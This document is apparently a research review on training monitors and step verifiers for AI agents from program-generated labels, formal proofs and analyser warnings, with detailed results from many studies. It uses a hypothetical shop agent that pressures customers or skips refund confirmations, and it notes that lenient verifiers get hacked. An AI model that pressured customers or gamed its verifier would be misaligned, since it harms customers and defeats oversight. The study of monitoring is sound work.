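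Zhang and colleagues score Claude9 by macro-averaged F1 because some classes are much rarer than others. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, *recall* is the share of violations found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The macro average gives each class equal weight, however rare it is.

| Clean labels | Clean labels only | Programs' labels (majority vote), then clean labels |
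|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The paper's text gives the final gap as 5%, which doesn't match its results table. A classifier that labeled every sentence fair would score about 0.11, so the model learned almost nothing from 12 clean labels alone. Even the best score, 0.58, is far below what a company would want from a monitor.

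The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zhu and colleagues count clean labels per class while Zhang and colleagues count them in total. A thousand labels spread over 77 intents is about 13 per intent, close to the roughly ten that were enough on the old tasks. A random sample of 200 sentences from Claude9 would contain fewer than 20 unfair ones, or two or three of each kind. Nobody knows where the crossover would fall with ten of each kind.

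A crossover point also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. On ChemProt, a task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues improved the labelling functions and moved the crossover in F1 from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600. But with 803 clean labels, accuracy was 77.8% with the labelling functions and 77.3% without them, so most of the benefit had disappeared well before the crossover.

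Unlike a fixed set of human labels, labelling programs can be run again on data from a new language or domain. Zhang and colleagues had labelling functions for English commands to a voice assistant. They translated Chinese and Japanese commands into English, ran the same functions and trained a model for each language on the labels. The crossover points were above 1,000, even though nobody had written any new functions. A shop that opened a travel business could similarly reuse its refund oracle to get exact labels for the refund rule in the new domain.

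These results set a baseline for the pressure rule. Any monitor trained on oracle labels has to beat the same model trained on a few dozen human-labelled conversations about pressure.

### Human labels for rare violations

Collecting even a few dozen labels per class takes a lot of reading when one class is rare. If 1% of conversations contain pressure, a reviewer who reads conversations at random must read about 5,000 to find 50 violations, which takes 250 hours at three minutes each. Finding ten violations would take about 1,000 conversations and 50 hours. At a base rate of one in a thousand, finding 50 violations would take 50,000 conversations. The shop would have to repeat this for every rule.

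Expert judgment is slower still. For *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Le and Babar (2024) spent 90 hours checking 195 source files for security faults, about 28 minutes per file. At that rate, 5,000 items would take more than 2,300 hours.

Labelling only the conversations that a program or existing monitor has flagged reduces the reading, but it finds only the kinds of violation that the flagger already detects. If one flag in ten is correct, 500 flagged conversations yield 50 violations. A monitor trained and tested on these could look excellent while missing every other kind, so the shop would still need a random sample to estimate what the flags leave out.

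### Label bias

A program labels only the cases that have some feature it can detect. *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (2023) studies the simplest version, in which a program assigns a text to a topic if it contains one of the topic's seed words. As with the film reviews, a classifier trained on those labels can learn the seed words and little else. Keeping only the labels with the highest classifier confidence doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier that has learned the seed words is most confident about texts that contain them. Deleting the seed words from the training texts works much better. Even deleting words at random helps, since it often removes the seed word. With words deleted, seed matching outperformed more sophisticated weak supervision methods on many popular datasets.

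The remedy works because a text about football contains plenty of other words about football. It would not work for the refund rule, because the program checks the order of the confirmation and the refund, and that order is itself the violation. If developers deleted either event from the trace, nobody could tell whether the agent had broken the rule.

Programs also make systematic mistakes, which harm training much more than random ones. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels in any group of similar traces are still right, so the best guess for each trace is still the true answer, and more data averages the errors away. If the errors instead all fall on customers who confirmed by telephone, which the program can't see, every label in that group is wrong. The model then gets a lower training loss by learning the mistake, and more data reinforces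 it. Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022) point out in *SepLL* that the errors of a labelling function depend on the input by definition, so methods built for random noise rest on the wrong assumption.

#### One-sided checks

A more treacherous kind of bias comes from checks that can prove a fault but can't prove its absence. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this *one-sided verifiability*. A program that fails a test has a bug, whereas a program that passes may have a bug that no test covers. They measured the effect on the answers of a small language model, Qwen3-4B:

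| Task | Check | Share of wrong answers that the check catches | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and domain constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the model's own search for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

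In the first four rows, a rejected answer is always wrong. In the last, 95.8% of rejected answers are.

In the TACO row, the tests catch 88% of wrong answers, yet most of the answers that pass are wrong because the model was wrong so often. The row's two figures imply that about 94% of its answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the tests would reject about 824 and pass 176, of which only about 62 would be right.

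Mislabeled violations are harder to notice when violations are rare. If a check catches 88 of the 100 violations in a set of 10,000 traces, 9,912 traces pass and only 12 of them are violations, so the label "compliant" is 99.9% accurate. But 12% of the violations have the wrong label, and they probably share whatever feature made the check miss them. The monitor learns to label this kind of violation compliant, and a test scored by the same check would count that error as correct.

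Xu and colleagues' remedy is to learn only from the failures, by making rejected answers less likely and treating passing answers as unlabelled. Averaged over the five tasks, a model trained this way solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 48.9% with GRPO, a standard method that also rewards passing answers. These models were learning to solve problems, so the result only suggests what might help a monitor. A monitor also needs some compliant examples, which a one-sided check can't supply.

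A formal oracle can determine both when its own rule was broken and when it was followed. If developers use its verdict as a label for a broader rule, a violation is still good evidence that the broader rule was broken, but a pass doesn't show that it was followed. For example, a third offer after the customer has pressed *decline* is good evidence of pressure, but an agent that never does this may still be pressuring customers by lying about how many places are left.

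Even a formal tool can be more reliable when it reports a fault than when it reports none. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) labelled AI-written programs with ESBMC, a model checker that follows a program's loops for a limited number of rounds and looks for an execution that goes wrong. Such an execution proves that the program has a fault, but finding none rules out faults only up to the limit. For this dataset the limit was a single round, so the checker missed faults that appeared in the second round of a loop. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) reports that numerous programs had been labelled "non-vulnerable" on this basis. For the second version of the dataset, the checker went deeper until it either found a fault or ran out of new states, and it found more vulnerabilities. The rule "Every refund is eventually followed by a receipt" stays open while an agent is running, and a developer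 who recorded "open" as "compliant" when labelling agent traces would make the same error.

### Classifiers that memorise their labelling functions

A classifier trained this way could learn the task, or it could learn to predict the programs' outputs. Stephan and colleagues built a model, SepLL, designed to separate the two. It turns a text into a list of numbers and passes them to two branches. One branch scores the possible labels, such as spam or not spam, and the other scores each program. The researchers train the model only to predict, from the sum of the two branches, which programs assigned the text a label. At test time, they take the answer from the first branch alone.

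The first branch was supposed to hold only the task, but it also kept a great deal of information about the programs. On test texts, it predicted by itself which functions had fired, with an average F1 of 88.5%. Part of this is unavoidable, because knowing that a message is spam already narrows down which functions could have fired.

Stephan and colleagues sorted the test texts by how many functions fired on them. On most datasets, the model did almost as well on texts where none had fired as on the others, even though it had demonstrably memorised much about its label source. This is direct evidence of coverage expansion. The exception was Spouse, a dataset where the model must decide whether a sentence says that two people are married. The functions for Spouse cover only 26% of the training sentences, the lowest share of any dataset. Low coverage can't be the whole explanation, since the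 functions for a set of text messages cover just 41% and the model showed no such gap there.

The amount of pretraining seems to determine whether a model first learns the true labels or the programs' labels. Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of the language model RoBERTa on program-written labels and tested them against both sets of labels. Versions pretrained on one million or ten million words fitted the programs' labels sooner and struggled to do better than the programs. The standard version, pretrained on far more text, at first agreed more with the true labels, even though it was trained only on the programs' labels. As training went on, its predictions moved closer to the programs' labels. Training therefore has to stop before this shift goes too far, and choosing when to stop requires clean labels.

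This warning sign disappears when the labels are exact, because even a monitor that is learning a shortcut gets closer to the true verdicts on covered cases.

To test which clean labels best undo the bias, Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of clean examples that the programs had already labeled correctly. Results were best when that share was around 50% and fell substantially once it rose above 70%. The useful examples are those that contradict the programs, which suggests that the shop's human reviewers should spend their time on conversations where the trained monitor is likely to be wrong, such as a pushy sales pitch that involves no tool calls.

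### Bug detectors that learn from analysers

Software security offers a close parallel to the monitor and has a longer record of testing on real cases. A *static analyser* is a program that reads source code without running it and warns only about error patterns that someone has written down. Several groups have trained neural networks on analysers' warnings, or on artificial bugs, hoping to detect real bugs.

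In *Neural Bug Finding*, Habib and Pradel (2019) ran Error Prone, an analyser that Google uses, on 112 Java projects. They trained a separate network for each of the 20 most common warnings. Each network received the first 50 words and symbols of a piece of code and predicted whether Error Prone had flagged it.

On test sets with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged pieces of code, the networks had a median precision of 91% and a median recall of 94%. Precision can be much lower on real code, where the two are not balanced. For example, one warning is for classes that redefine how to compare two objects but don't redefine a related function. It had 590 flagged examples and 673,446 unflagged ones. The network for this warning had 98% precision on the balanced test but 8% at the natural ratio, because it had learned to flag any code that begins by defining a comparison. Its false positive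 rate was only about 1%, but unflagged code was so common that false alarms outnumbered correct ones by eleven to one.

Habib and Pradel tried choosing unflagged training examples that resembled the flagged ones, so that the network would have to learn the actual difference between them. Median precision at the natural ratio rose only from 0.46% to 0.59%. Training on all the unflagged code raised median precision to 71% but lowered median recall to 31%.

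Some networks succeeded without access to the evidence. Whether a method should carry the `@Override` annotation depends on what its parent class contains, which the networks never saw. The network for this warning had learned that methods with certain names, such as `toString`, nearly always need the annotation. That rule works for common names but fails for unusual ones. A monitor could similarly learn that refunds late at night are usually unconfirmed.

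Habib and Pradel thought the networks were unlikely to outperform the analyser that had labelled their training data. Their experiment couldn't have shown a network doing so, because it counted code as having no bug whenever the analyser reported none. A network that found a real bug the analyser had missed would have been marked wrong.

#### Artificial bugs and real ones

Deliberately inserting faults into code is another easy way to get exact labels. The best-known collection of such code is the Juliet test suite. According to *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), it contains about 64,000 small synthetic cases, which a centre at the US National Security Agency created to test static analysers. The labels are correct by construction, but the code looks little like real software.

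*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on artificial bugs could exceed 90% accuracy in tests while fewer than one in ten of their alarms on real software were correct. Further training on real bugs largely fixed this for the three kinds of bug studied. This resembles the method that worked for text, which was to train first on easily produced labels and then on a smaller number of realistic ones.

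In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained four detectors separately on each of four datasets: one labelled by hand, two built from the records of security fixes, and Juliet. The detectors transferred poorly between datasets that differed in character. Lu and Lagaisse then collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards, with the code before and after each fix. They tested two of the trained detectors and four general language models on this code. Performance dropped sharply, and most models could not reliably find the vulnerabilities or tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

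The two versions that the detectors failed to tell apart often differ by only a few characters, so a detector that classifies both the same way is responding to the kind of code and not to the fault. The base rates also differed, with 37% of functions vulnerable in Juliet and 2% in the new collection. Detectors trained on real, human-reported vulnerabilities also did badly, so the labels were not the only problem. Lu and Lagaisse cite an earlier re-evaluation, Real-Vul, in which some detectors lost up to 91 points of F1 under realistic conditions.

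#### Whether any detector went beyond its analyser

The most promising evidence comes from *D2A* (2021), a dataset from IBM Research. *D2A* takes commits (recorded changes to a program) that seemed to fix bugs and compares a static analyser's warnings on the code before and after each one. If a warning disappears after the change, *D2A* treats it as a real bug that the change fixed.

Le and Babar audited these labels for two widely used projects, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. In a sample of 68 commits from each, only 32% of the OpenSSL commits and 63% of the FFmpeg ones really fixed a vulnerability. The analyser-based labels also had little in common with the vulnerabilities that people had reported: just 33 of the 1,585 commits, about 2%, appeared in both sets. Le and Babar then trained detectors on each kind of label and tested all of them on files with human-reported vulnerabilities. These are the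 averages over the detectors they trained:

| Training labels | OpenSSL precision | OpenSSL recall | FFmpeg precision | FFmpeg recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 83% | 37% | 91% | 70% |
| Analyser-based (D2A) | 61% | 66% | 88% | 51% |
| Both | 62% | 71% | 89% | 75% |

For OpenSSL, a classifier trained on noisy labels from an analyser (the D2A dataset) found more of the human-reported vulnerabilities than one trained on clean human labels. But OpenSSL had only 141 human-labelled files, compared with 1,733 from D2A. For FFmpeg, where the two sets were similar in size, the classifier trained on clean labels did better.

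The detectors learned from one set of vulnerabilities and found another, which suggests coverage expansion, but two features of the study weaken that reading. First, a human-reported vulnerability absent from D2A isn't necessarily one that the analyser missed. Le and Babar could trace only 47 cases in which D2A had judged the commit harmless. About 1,190 were absent for unknown reasons, perhaps because the analyser had failed to run or someone had removed duplicates.

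Second, the detectors may have recognised files instead of faults. To keep hidden faults out of the clean examples, Le and Babar discarded every "non-vulnerable" file that shared a name with a file in a vulnerability fix, so every version of such a file left in the data counted as vulnerable. A detector trained on one version from D2A's labels could be marked correct just for recognising the same file in another version.

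A clean test would run the analyser on the human-reported vulnerabilities and score the detector only on those the analyser does not flag, in projects excluded from the detector's training data. Le and Babar could not rerun the analyser because it might take more than 12 hours on a single version of the code.

*Learning a Static Bug Finder from Data* (Wang and Wang, 2019) reports a neural detector that was more precise than established analysers on null pointer errors, a common cause of crashes, and found 50 new bugs in popular Java projects. Analysers commonly target these errors already, so the comparison shows only that the detector did better on a kind of bug they cover.

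In October 2026, it was still not known whether a classifier trained on a program's labels could find faults that the program's rules miss. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, fine-tuned small language models on evidence from the analyser Semgrep, supplemented with records of security fixes. The best model's share of correct verdicts rose from 4.8% to 96.6%. But the prompts contained the right verdict and the evidence for it, so the score measures how well a model reports a finding it has been given. In a further trial, the model correctly labelled five faulty Linux functions that none of Semgrep's rules had flagged. Akhond and colleagues do not count this as detection, and say that whether their approach can find vulnerabilities that the analyser's rules miss "remains open".

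If a language model trained on a static analyser's labels finds vulnerabilities that the analyser misses, it may have learned to do so in pretraining. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) tested three general language models, with no training on analysers' output, on ten C# projects containing 63 known vulnerabilities. Their mean F1 scores were between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for three commercial-grade analysers. Showing what an analyser's labels added to any future success therefore requires testing the same model before and after training on them.

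## Experiments that train on formal proofs and test on ordinary language

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi and colleagues compared the same models before and after training on a program's labels on reasoning instead of code. They trained process reward models (PRMs) on formal steps and tested them on English ones. They call their method FoVer.

### How a solver labels one step

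A step follows from its premises if the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. A solver can check this by combining the premises with the negation of the conclusion and looking for truth values that satisfy them all. If there are none, the combined formula is *unsatisfiable* and the step is correct. Otherwise, the values it finds are a counterexample and the step is incorrect.

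The example in the paper has three facts: A → B, B → C, and A. The goal is to show C. To give the letters some content, let A be "the kettle arrived broken", B "the order qualifies for a refund" and C "the shop pays the return postage". The arrow means "if … then", so A → B is the same as "not A, or B". Suppose a model offers this two-step solution:

| Step | Premises used | Conclusion | Formula given to the solver | Result | Label |
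|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B, A | B | (not A or B) and A and (not B) | unsatisfiable | correct |
| 2 | B, A → B | C | B and (not A or B) and (not C) | satisfiable | incorrect |

In the first formula, A must be true, which forces B to be true and contradicts "not B". The second formula holds whenever B is true and C is false, so the solver rejects step 2. C follows from the full list of facts, but the model cited A → B instead of B → C, and the label applies to the inference as the model wrote it.

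For mathematical proofs, Kamoi and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant that normally stops at the first error. To check every step, they ran it once per step, each time marking all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept them without proof. In one proof about a person's age, the last step replaced 2010 − 2022 + 2005 with 83, and Isabelle rejected only that step.

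Checking steps one at a time misses some errors. Suppose the facts are B, B → C and C → A, and the goal is A. A solution that says "assume A, therefore A" contains no invalid inference, but it proves nothing. Kamoi and colleagues kept the checking simple by leaving out logic solutions that make assumptions, including proofs by contradiction, so their labels cover faults within a single inference. Labels of this kind contain no examples of faults that build up over several steps, as pressure on a customer can build up over a conversation in which each message is harmless by itself.

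### The data and the training

Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions. The dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. The solver Z3 labelled 20,000 steps from FLDx2, a collection of multi-step logic problems, and Isabelle labelled 20,000 from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. Z3 took less than ten minutes to label all of its steps, while Isabelle took about three seconds per step.

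Kamoi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same two models to judge steps. The model reads the problem and the solution so far, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". If *r* is the probability it gives to "correct", and *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss for that step is

−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

A model that is 90% sure a step is correct has a loss of 0.11 if the label agrees and 2.30 if it doesn't.

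The experimenters tried four learning rates and kept the one that did best on ordinary-language problems with known answers. Zhu and colleagues criticised weak-supervision studies for a similar dependence on clean examples. Choosing among only four rates probably had little effect on the results, but a shop with no labels for its pressure rule couldn't choose a learning rate this way.

### Large gains on maths steps, uneven gains elsewhere

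ProcessBench is a set of maths solutions in English in which people have marked the first wrong step. Training on the formal steps raised AUROC on all four of its parts:

| Problems | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.700 | 0.812 | 0.755 | 0.866 |
| MATH | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.880 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.840 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.639 | 0.763 | 0.736 | 0.845 |
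| Mean | 0.674 | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.858 |

The proofs in the training data were at the level of GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, but the gains on Omni-MATH are about as large, so some of the improvement is also easy-to-hard transfer. ProcessBench is easier in one respect, because its makers discarded the 30% of annotated solutions on which annotators disagreed too much. A test set for the pressure rule that dropped contested cases would leave out much of what makes the rule difficult.

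For other kinds of tasks, Kamoi and colleagues used *best-of-7* selection. A language model wrote seven solutions to each problem, the PRM scored every step, and they selected the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. They then measured the percentage of selected solutions with the right answer.

| Tasks | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
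| Logic in English | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Maths in English | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (free time slots, swapped objects, word sorting) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro-NoMath (exam questions without maths) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

Llama gained more on language inference and BIG-Bench Hard than on the logic and maths it had trained for, whereas Qwen's scores barely changed on either group. The experimenters used 250 questions from each large benchmark, so Llama's loss on the exam questions was five questions and Qwen's gain was six, both too small to mean much. Llama's gain on language inference is more reliable, since it answered 30 more of the 250 questions correctly on one of the two benchmarks.

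Best-of-7 is a coarse test of a monitor, because good judgment can improve the score only when the seven solutions include both right and wrong answers. *SAPO* (2026) adds that a correct final answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were correct, and argues that outcome-based scores give a biased picture of a PRM. The ProcessBench results are therefore more informative about monitoring, but they cover only maths. For the tasks furthest from formal proof, FoVer has only the weaker Best-of-7 evidence.

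Kamoi and colleagues also trained Llama on each half of the data separately and tested it on five benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 75.3%. Training on logic steps alone raised the average to 79.4%, on proof steps alone to 80.4%, and on both together to 80.8%. The mixture did best on the three benchmarks that resembled neither source. On English logic problems it scored 41.2%, compared with 46.0% for logic steps alone. This is the pattern one would hope for in domain generalization, but the evidence is weak because the overall gap between proof steps alone and the mixture is about five questions in 1,250.

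Training on a random 10,000 of the 40,000 steps worked about as well as training on all of them. One plausible explanation is that the base model can already recognise many bad inferences, and training mostly gets it to report them. If so, stronger models should gain less, and the one available test is consistent with this. Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, went from 86.5% to 87.2% on the same five benchmarks, and its score on grade-school maths fell from 93.2% to 91.6%. Training removed about 5% of its wrong selections, compared with 22% of Llama's. A gain of nine questions in 1,250 is hard to distinguish from no gain, though Kamoi and colleagues present it as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of model.

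### A checker with no tolerance

One maths problem in the tests is to find the integer *x* that satisfies 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. One solution reached 4.2 < *x* < 5.44, rounding 245/45 = 5.444… to two decimals. The rounding is harmless because 5 is the only integer in the range either way. The untrained Llama scored this step 1.00, and the FoVer-trained version scored it 0.68. A threshold of 0.5 would still accept the step. However, best-of-7 selection ranks each solution by its lowest step score, so this solution could lose to a worse one.

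A formal checker rejects 5.44 as the value of 245/45 because the two aren't exactly equal, so exact labels contain no examples of an approximation that is good enough for its purpose. Kamoi and colleagues describe this single case and don't measure how common the problem is. A monitor trained on the shop's refund rule could be too strict in the same way. If its oracle accepts only a button press as confirmation, the monitor might not count "yes, go ahead" as confirmation. Many sales conversations also contain a polite reminder that falls well short of pressure, and no oracle label shows where a reminder becomes pressure.

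Prompted language models usually have the opposite fault. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these models tend to accept flawed solutions. The researchers made models stricter without training them, by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. When the researchers applied this vector to every case, the models caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

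This could mean that FoVer's labels only made the models stricter. The AUROC results rule out the simplest version of that explanation, in which training lowered every score by the same amount, because that would have left AUROC unchanged. The trained models must have become better at ranking bad steps below good ones. Strictness may also be the less harmful fault when developers use a verifier to train an agent. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found that lenient verifiers did more damage than strict ones for the same amount of error.

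### The rule stays the same

In both training and testing, FoVer instructs its models to answer "correct" if the reasoning is "logically valid and mathematically sound". Only the notation and the subject change. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can learn from symbolic proofs to judge whether a step follows, and then apply that to English. This is useful, but going from a rule about refunds to a rule about pressure is a much bigger change. Even for a single rule, the error bound that *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) derives for FoVer-style models loosens as the test tasks become less like the training tasks.

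Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the transfer works because a PRM outputs a one-word verdict in both settings. Earlier researchers had instead trained models to write symbolic reasoning, and reported little benefit for ordinary reasoning until they converted the symbols into English. If Kamoi and colleagues are right, similar transfer is more likely to work for monitors, since a verdict on any rule can take the same form.

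The study lacks two controls that would show what the formal labels contributed. The first is to train on the same 40,000 steps with the labels shuffled. The untrained models had only an instruction on how to answer, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the format. Any gain that remained with shuffled labels could not be due to their correctness. The second is to train the same models on the same number of English steps, labelled by people or by another language model. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains PRMs on step labels from language models, so such data is practical to make.

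The paper compares FoVer with existing PRMs, including one trained on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on steps of maths solutions. In best-of-7 selection, that PRM scored 56.4% on language inference and 67.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, below both the FoVer-trained Qwen and the untrained one. This suggests that the benefits of human labels for maths don't automatically carry over to other subjects. However, the PRM was built from a maths-specialised version of Qwen with a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

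### Lean labels for proofs in English

The closest follow-up, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), includes a better comparison. Claude models wrote proofs in which every English sentence came with a line of code for Lean, another proof assistant. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes were genuine. Lean then checked the code. Sentences before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the sentence whose code failed and everything after it were labelled "incorrect". The dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The verifier trained on it reads only the English.

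In FoVer, the model has to carry what it learned from symbols to English. In LeanPRM, the labels make that move before training starts, so they are only as good as the match between each sentence and its line of code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the match by having Claude Opus 5 review a sample of proofs without seeing the labels:

| Label from Lean | Proofs reviewed | Reviewer disagreed |
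|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 47 | 20 |

Unlike the one-sided checks used for software, this check is reliable when a step passes but often unreliable when it fails, because the code can be faulty even when the mathematics is sound. One rejected step correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but its code named the library theorem in a form that Lean's library didn't accept. The researchers removed four classes of failure that were mostly of this kind. In each of the two largest remaining classes, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. An exact checker can produce quite inexact labels when a model has to translate the steps into code, and a verifier could learn the pattern in the mistakes.

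The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the same recipe and the same number of updates on three kinds of data. Each test has its own measure, so the percentages in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained | Trained to solve maths problems | Trained on human labels (PRM800K) | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
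| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The second column shows that practice at solving problems doesn't by itself produce a good verifier. On Hard2Verify, a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 50%, so the untrained model's 37.1% probably includes many answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Comparing the Lean-trained verifier with the one trained on human labels avoids this problem, because both learned the same answer format. The Lean-trained verifier did better on four of the five tests. The first test deserves less weight because it came from the same pipeline as the training data.

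It still isn't clear whether the labels from Lean caused the improvement on proofs. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a short final answer, whereas the Lean data contains full proofs. The Lean-trained verifier scored higher than the PRM800K-trained one on proofs but eight points lower on ProcessBench, which has short solutions like those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the proofs.

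Strictness may explain part of the loss. Lean rejects a true statement that the proof hasn't justified, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in a longer training run, the number of steps that the verifier flagged before the human-marked error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The training data changed between the first two points, so this trend is only suggestive. The verifier trained on human labels was too lenient. It accepted about 79% of the olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench, while human graders passed only 30%.

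Stronger models again gained less on some tests. Training on Lean labels raised the 4B model's score on Hard2Verify by 36 points and the 8B model's by 14, and the 8B model's score on ProcessBench didn't improve at all. On IMO-GradingBench the 8B model still gained about nine points, reaching 67.2%, but prompted commercial models scored between 80.7% and 85.4% without this training. Zhou and colleagues also point out that specialised verifiers go out of date quickly, and that general Qwen3 models already outperform much larger step checkers built on the previous generation. General ability also seems to matter in the opposite direction, from ordinary language to formal proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell correct formal proofs from subtly wrong ones, found that general skill at judging answers transferred better than training specific to theorem proving.

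Neither study shows whether formal labels would improve the best model a developer could otherwise use as a monitor. The largest model trained in either study has eight billion parameters.

Other work uses checked steps but provides less evidence about transfer. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) and *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reward the model that does the reasoning and don't train a monitor. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a PRM for the task of translating problems into a solver's language. Z3 marks a step as bad if the code is malformed, or if the constraints so far contradict each other in a problem known to have a solution. A language model grades the remaining steps, so their labels are that model's judgments and reflect any biases it has.

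### Verifiers for free-form answers

A verifier is easier to move to new subjects when an expert has already written the right answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Only 45.4% of these questions have a short answer that a simple matching program can check, compared with 60.3% of their maths questions. The other answers are phrases or explanations that a student could word in many ways.

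Su and colleagues trained a verifier with seven billion parameters to decide whether the end of a solution agrees with the expert's answer. Its training labels came from a model about ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B, rather than from a formal oracle. The larger model judged 160,000 attempts at 40,000 questions. The researchers then trained another model to answer questions, using the verifier's verdicts as rewards, and compared the result with training on rewards from an answer-matching program.

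| Training questions | Exam accuracy, matching program | Exam accuracy, learned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More training on the matching program's rewards made the model worse. An exact program can apparently give bad rewards outside the cases it was built for. The learned verifier also did better on two question collections not used in its training (39.8% to 29.4% and 44.0% to 33.9%). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

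These figures measure the model that learned from the verifier, so they are only indirect evidence of the verifier's own accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B both supplied the labels and graded the final tests, which could favour a verifier that had copied its mistakes. Its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4o, a model from another company, so the distortion is probably modest. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

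The verifier also needs the expert's answer every time it runs. Its rule is that the answer must agree with the reference, whether the subject is chemistry or law, so the experiment again applies the same rule to a different subject. The pressure rule has no reference answer. To supply one, a person would have to decide whether the agent had pressured the customer in each conversation, and the shop would then not need the monitor.

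## Experiments that withhold whole domains or kinds of misconduct

In the experiments with formal proofs, the notation and the subject changed between training and testing, but the rule did not. Other researchers have made larger changes, by removing a whole category of data from training and then testing on it. The category might be a website, a style of picture or a kind of misconduct. For the shop's monitor, such a change could mean any of the following:

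- *Harder cases.* The monitor trained on short conversations with an obvious missing confirmation, and now reads a long one with two orders and a change of mind.
- *New subject matter.* It trained on kettles and now reads about flights.
- *A new meaning of "violation".* It trained on missing confirmations and now has to judge pressure.

The pressure rule requires a monitor to handle a change of meaning, but many experiments combine this change with harder cases and new subjects in one score. Monitors usually keep much of their skill on harder cases and new subjects, though the loss on new subjects has ranged from two or three points of accuracy to more than 16 points of AUROC. When the meaning changes, results range from a modest gain to scores below chance.

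### Choosing a model without target labels

Suppose the shop's owner has labelled traces from four businesses (electronics, flights, hotels and banking). A *leave-one-domain-out* test trains a monitor on three of them, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each business has been held out once. The average of the four scores estimates how a monitor would do on a fifth business, if the fifth differs from the four about as much as they differ from one another. That assumption is reasonable for a car-hire firm, but much less so for the pressure rule, which has no oracle.

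The design also makes it hard to choose between trained models, because developers have no spare data resembling the test. If monitor A scores 96% on spare refund and address cases and monitor B scores 95%, the shop will choose A, even if B is far better at judging pressure. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on validation data from the training domains often did badly on the test domain.

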